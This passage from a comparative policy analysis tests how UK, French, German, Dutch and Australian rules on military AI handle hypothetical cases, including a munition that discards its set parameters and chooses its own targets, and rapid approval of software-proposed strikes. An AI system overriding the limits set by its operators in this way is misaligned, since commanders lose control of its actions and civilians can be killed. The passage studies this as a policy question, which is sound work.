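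The result under Dutch policy is the same. A weapon that sets its own target criteria comes close to the fully autonomous class that the government rejects. The advisers also want a weapon to switch itself off when it leaves its area.

The British policy probably forbids the munition, though this is less certain. The UK Ministry of Defence gives two examples of human involvement, and neither applies, because nobody is supervising the munition and it has discarded its parameters. An official would have a weak case for counting something else as human involvement, such as the testing done years before. The ministry's principles anticipate systems that learn and change after they enter service, but they require people to keep reviewing how such systems perform. JSP 936 would also oblige users to withdraw the weapon once it had behaved outside acceptable bounds, but that would be too late to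 protect the village.

No Australian clause deals directly with a weapon that changes its own limits. The closest is the principle that AI must "perform reliably against well-defined use cases". The munition would fail this test if the department had defined its use as attacking armoured vehicles in one square, but might pass if the defined use was finding military transport anywhere in a province. The Accountable Officer would have to decide, with legal advice.

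If the munition killed a lorry driver in the village, the lieutenant-colonel could truthfully say that she never ordered an attack there. That would be a fair defence if nobody had told her what the software could do. Investigators would then turn to the people who designed that capability or approved it in testing. In Australia, the current Accountable Officer would answer for the outcome in any case.

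Investigators would also have to rule out enemy tampering before blaming either the officer or the engineers, because from the ground a munition redirected by an enemy looks the same as one that redirected itself. The Defense Ethics Committee warns that an attacker could break into a weapon's software and change its targeting functions, or poison the data from which it learns.

### Software that proposes targets for quick approval

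The British Army's Project Asgard links sensors to artillery, tanks, rockets and soldiers. Drone Wars UK reports that the aim is to find and strike targets faster and to make the Army "ten times more lethal". Veñegas describes Australia as turning towards decision aids that add to human judgement rather than replace it. With systems like these, an officer's approval may be the last human decision, because nobody can recall an artillery shell once it has been fired.

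If such software proposes sixty targets in ten minutes and one officer has to approve or reject them all, she has ten seconds for each. That is enough time to glance at a picture and a map, but not to find out who lives next door.

Ten seconds can be enough for a commander to approve a target if other people have done the work beforehand. If her staff have spent two days establishing that a valley contains only enemy rocket launchers, she needs only to check that the picture shows a launcher in that valley. If the software proposes a house that nobody has examined before, ten seconds is far too short. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what remains for her to check.

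None of the five governments has published a minimum time. British ministers say that any system supporting targeting needs context-appropriate human involvement, which leaves officials to decide the pace. The UK Ministry of Defence also wants staff to understand the systems they use, which it says may include knowing how they can fail. An officer who knew that the software confused tractors with launchers could at least use her ten seconds to check whether the target was a tractor.

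The French committee's 2021 opinion leaves out decision-support software, so its 2025 opinion applies. The 2025 opinion, which the Ministry of the Armed Forces published, calls for checks on doubtful results "whenever possible", but such checks will seldom be possible when there are only ten seconds for each target.

German policy comes closest to a usable rule. In an annex to its concept, the BMVg says that AI's role is purely supportive and that people should always check that its output is plausible. Approving sixty proposals without checking them would break that rule. The ministry also says that systems must not steer a decision through manipulative displays or suggestive wording. A screen would do this if it labelled a picture "confirmed enemy" when the software had found only a possible match. The ministry wants staff in critical areas to keep practising without AI, which should help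 the officer notice when a proposal makes no sense.

Dutch policy on autonomous weapons does not clearly cover this software, because the software does not attack anything. The ministers accepted explainable AI as a basis for buying and using weapons, but explanations are of little use if an officer has no time to read them. Australia's policy settings do cover such software. The Australian Department of Defence requires personnel to exercise "informed judgement and care", and the Accountable Officer must ensure that the control model allows them to do so.

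If a family dies in the house, the approving officer is the obvious person to blame in all five countries, because her name is on the approval. She may deserve only part of the blame, because her headquarters made careful work impossible by demanding sixty decisions in ten minutes, and someone else accepted software that produced them at that rate. JSP 936 states that the operator is not solely responsible, and in Australia the Accountable Officer and every other official answer for their own part. The French committee wants the responsibilities of manufacturers, annotators and supervisors settled in advance. German policy warns that responsibility can become diffuse and insists that it stays with people, but does not say how to divide it between the officer and her headquarters. Dutch policy does not address how to divide responsibility for this kind of software.

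### The verdicts side by side

An entry marked "probably" rests on an inference from the text. The French entries refer to the committee's opinions unless they mention the government.

| Case | United Kingdom | France | Germany | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Permits (2022 policy, ship example) | Permits (P6) | Permits (section 2.3) | Permits (crew can intervene; 2022 letter) | Permits; AI settings may not apply |
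| Munition without a link, vehicles, empty land | Official decides (2022 policy, parameters) | Permits (PALWS definition, G6); government text unclear | Official decides (sections 3.3.4.1 and 3.3.5) | Official decides (wider loop; 2021 criteria) | Accountable Officer decides (control model) |
| Same munition, people, town | Official decides; no express ban | Official decides; no express ban | Probably forbids (section 2.3) | Probably forbids (meaningful human control) | Accountable Officer decides; no express ban |
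| Weapon that changes its own limits | Probably forbids (2022 policy, parameters) | Forbids (G6, G7) | Forbids (section 3.3.5) | Forbids (rejection of fully autonomous weapons) | No direct answer; Accountable Officer decides |
| Software with approval in seconds | Official decides; no minimum time | Official decides (2025 opinion) | Permits if the officer checks plausibility (annex 5.2.2) | No clear answer | Accountable Officer decides ("informed judgement") |
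| Who answers for a wrongful death | Operators and commanders; others for their own parts | Commanders for the framework; engineers for the functions they approved | People who chose the use and settings; no named office | Commander and person who activated the weapon; also the state | Accountable Officer; all officials for their own parts |

The law of armed conflict would almost certainly forbid the attack by the munition over the town, even where the table shows that a policy leaves the decision to an official.

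### One ally uses another's weapon

Suppose a British battalion and a German one are fighting side by side in a NATO operation. The British run out of munitions, and the Germans hand over twenty of theirs. A British major sets the area, time and type of target, and her soldiers launch one, which kills a farmer.

The British commitments apply to the launch because they depend on who uses the weapon, not who made it. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK Government said its ethical principles govern "any UK use of AI" to enhance military capabilities. The 2022 policy promises clear human responsibility "whenever UK forces deploy" weapons that incorporate AI. It makes no exception for a borrowed weapon, so the major could not defend herself by showing that German policy would have allowed the attack.

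If the loan went the other way, German standards would apply for the same reason. For military AI outside the EU's AI Act, the BMVg commits to buying *and using* only systems that meet its legal and ethical standards. The French committee's refusal likewise concerns French forces' use of LAWS, wherever the weapons come from. The Australian settings cover AI "for use by" the department, which fits a borrowed munition at least as well as one it developed. The published Dutch texts do not mention borrowed weapons, but their emphasis on the commander who decides to use a weapon suggests that the borrower's standards would apply there too.

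International law supports this reading. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its own armed forces. Britain would therefore be responsible to other states if the attack was unlawful. Germany could share responsibility if it had knowingly helped, for example by handing over the munitions after the major had said she meant to use them against civilians.

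The practical difficulty is sharing information about the weapon. British policy requires the major and her superiors to understand it, and the UK Ministry of Defence says allied forces must understand it too. German policy restricts sensitive details, such as a system's architecture, to people who need to know them, and calls for controls on access by nationals of other states. A British duty holder needs the German test results to decide whether the major can control the munition. If the Germans will not release them, he should refuse the loan. Refusing would be hard in the middle of a battle, so the two ministries would have to exchange the files beforehand. British lawyers would also need to do their own Article 36 review, since the munition is new to British forces.

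NATO may make this easier. The BMVg intends to adopt the alliance's toolkit for assessing responsible AI if the current tests succeed, and to add national requirements only where law or politics requires them. With a common test report, each ally would not have to start again. France may be more reluctant to rely on shared testing, because the Defense Ethics Committee wants national control over the technology in a PALWS's critical functions.

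Weapons that allies build together raise the same problem earlier. Sauer's paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives the example of FCAS, Germany's combat aircraft programme with France and Spain. The partners have to agree on what the software may do before anyone knows which air force will use it.

The answer is less certain when command is also mixed. Suppose the British major gives the order but a German sergeant launches the munition, and the German rules require more human interaction than the British ones. The AfD asked the Bundesregierung about a related danger, that technical alignment with American or British AI standards could undermine Germany's own criteria. The German concept mentions conflicting foreign laws only in a passage on compliance checks, and the example there is personal data, not the use of force.

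Allies usually handle such conflicts through national caveats, limits a government places on what its troops may do under a foreign commander. None of the five policies contains a caveat for autonomous weapons. Unless the German government had issued one for this operation, the sergeant would have to ask his German superiors before he launched.
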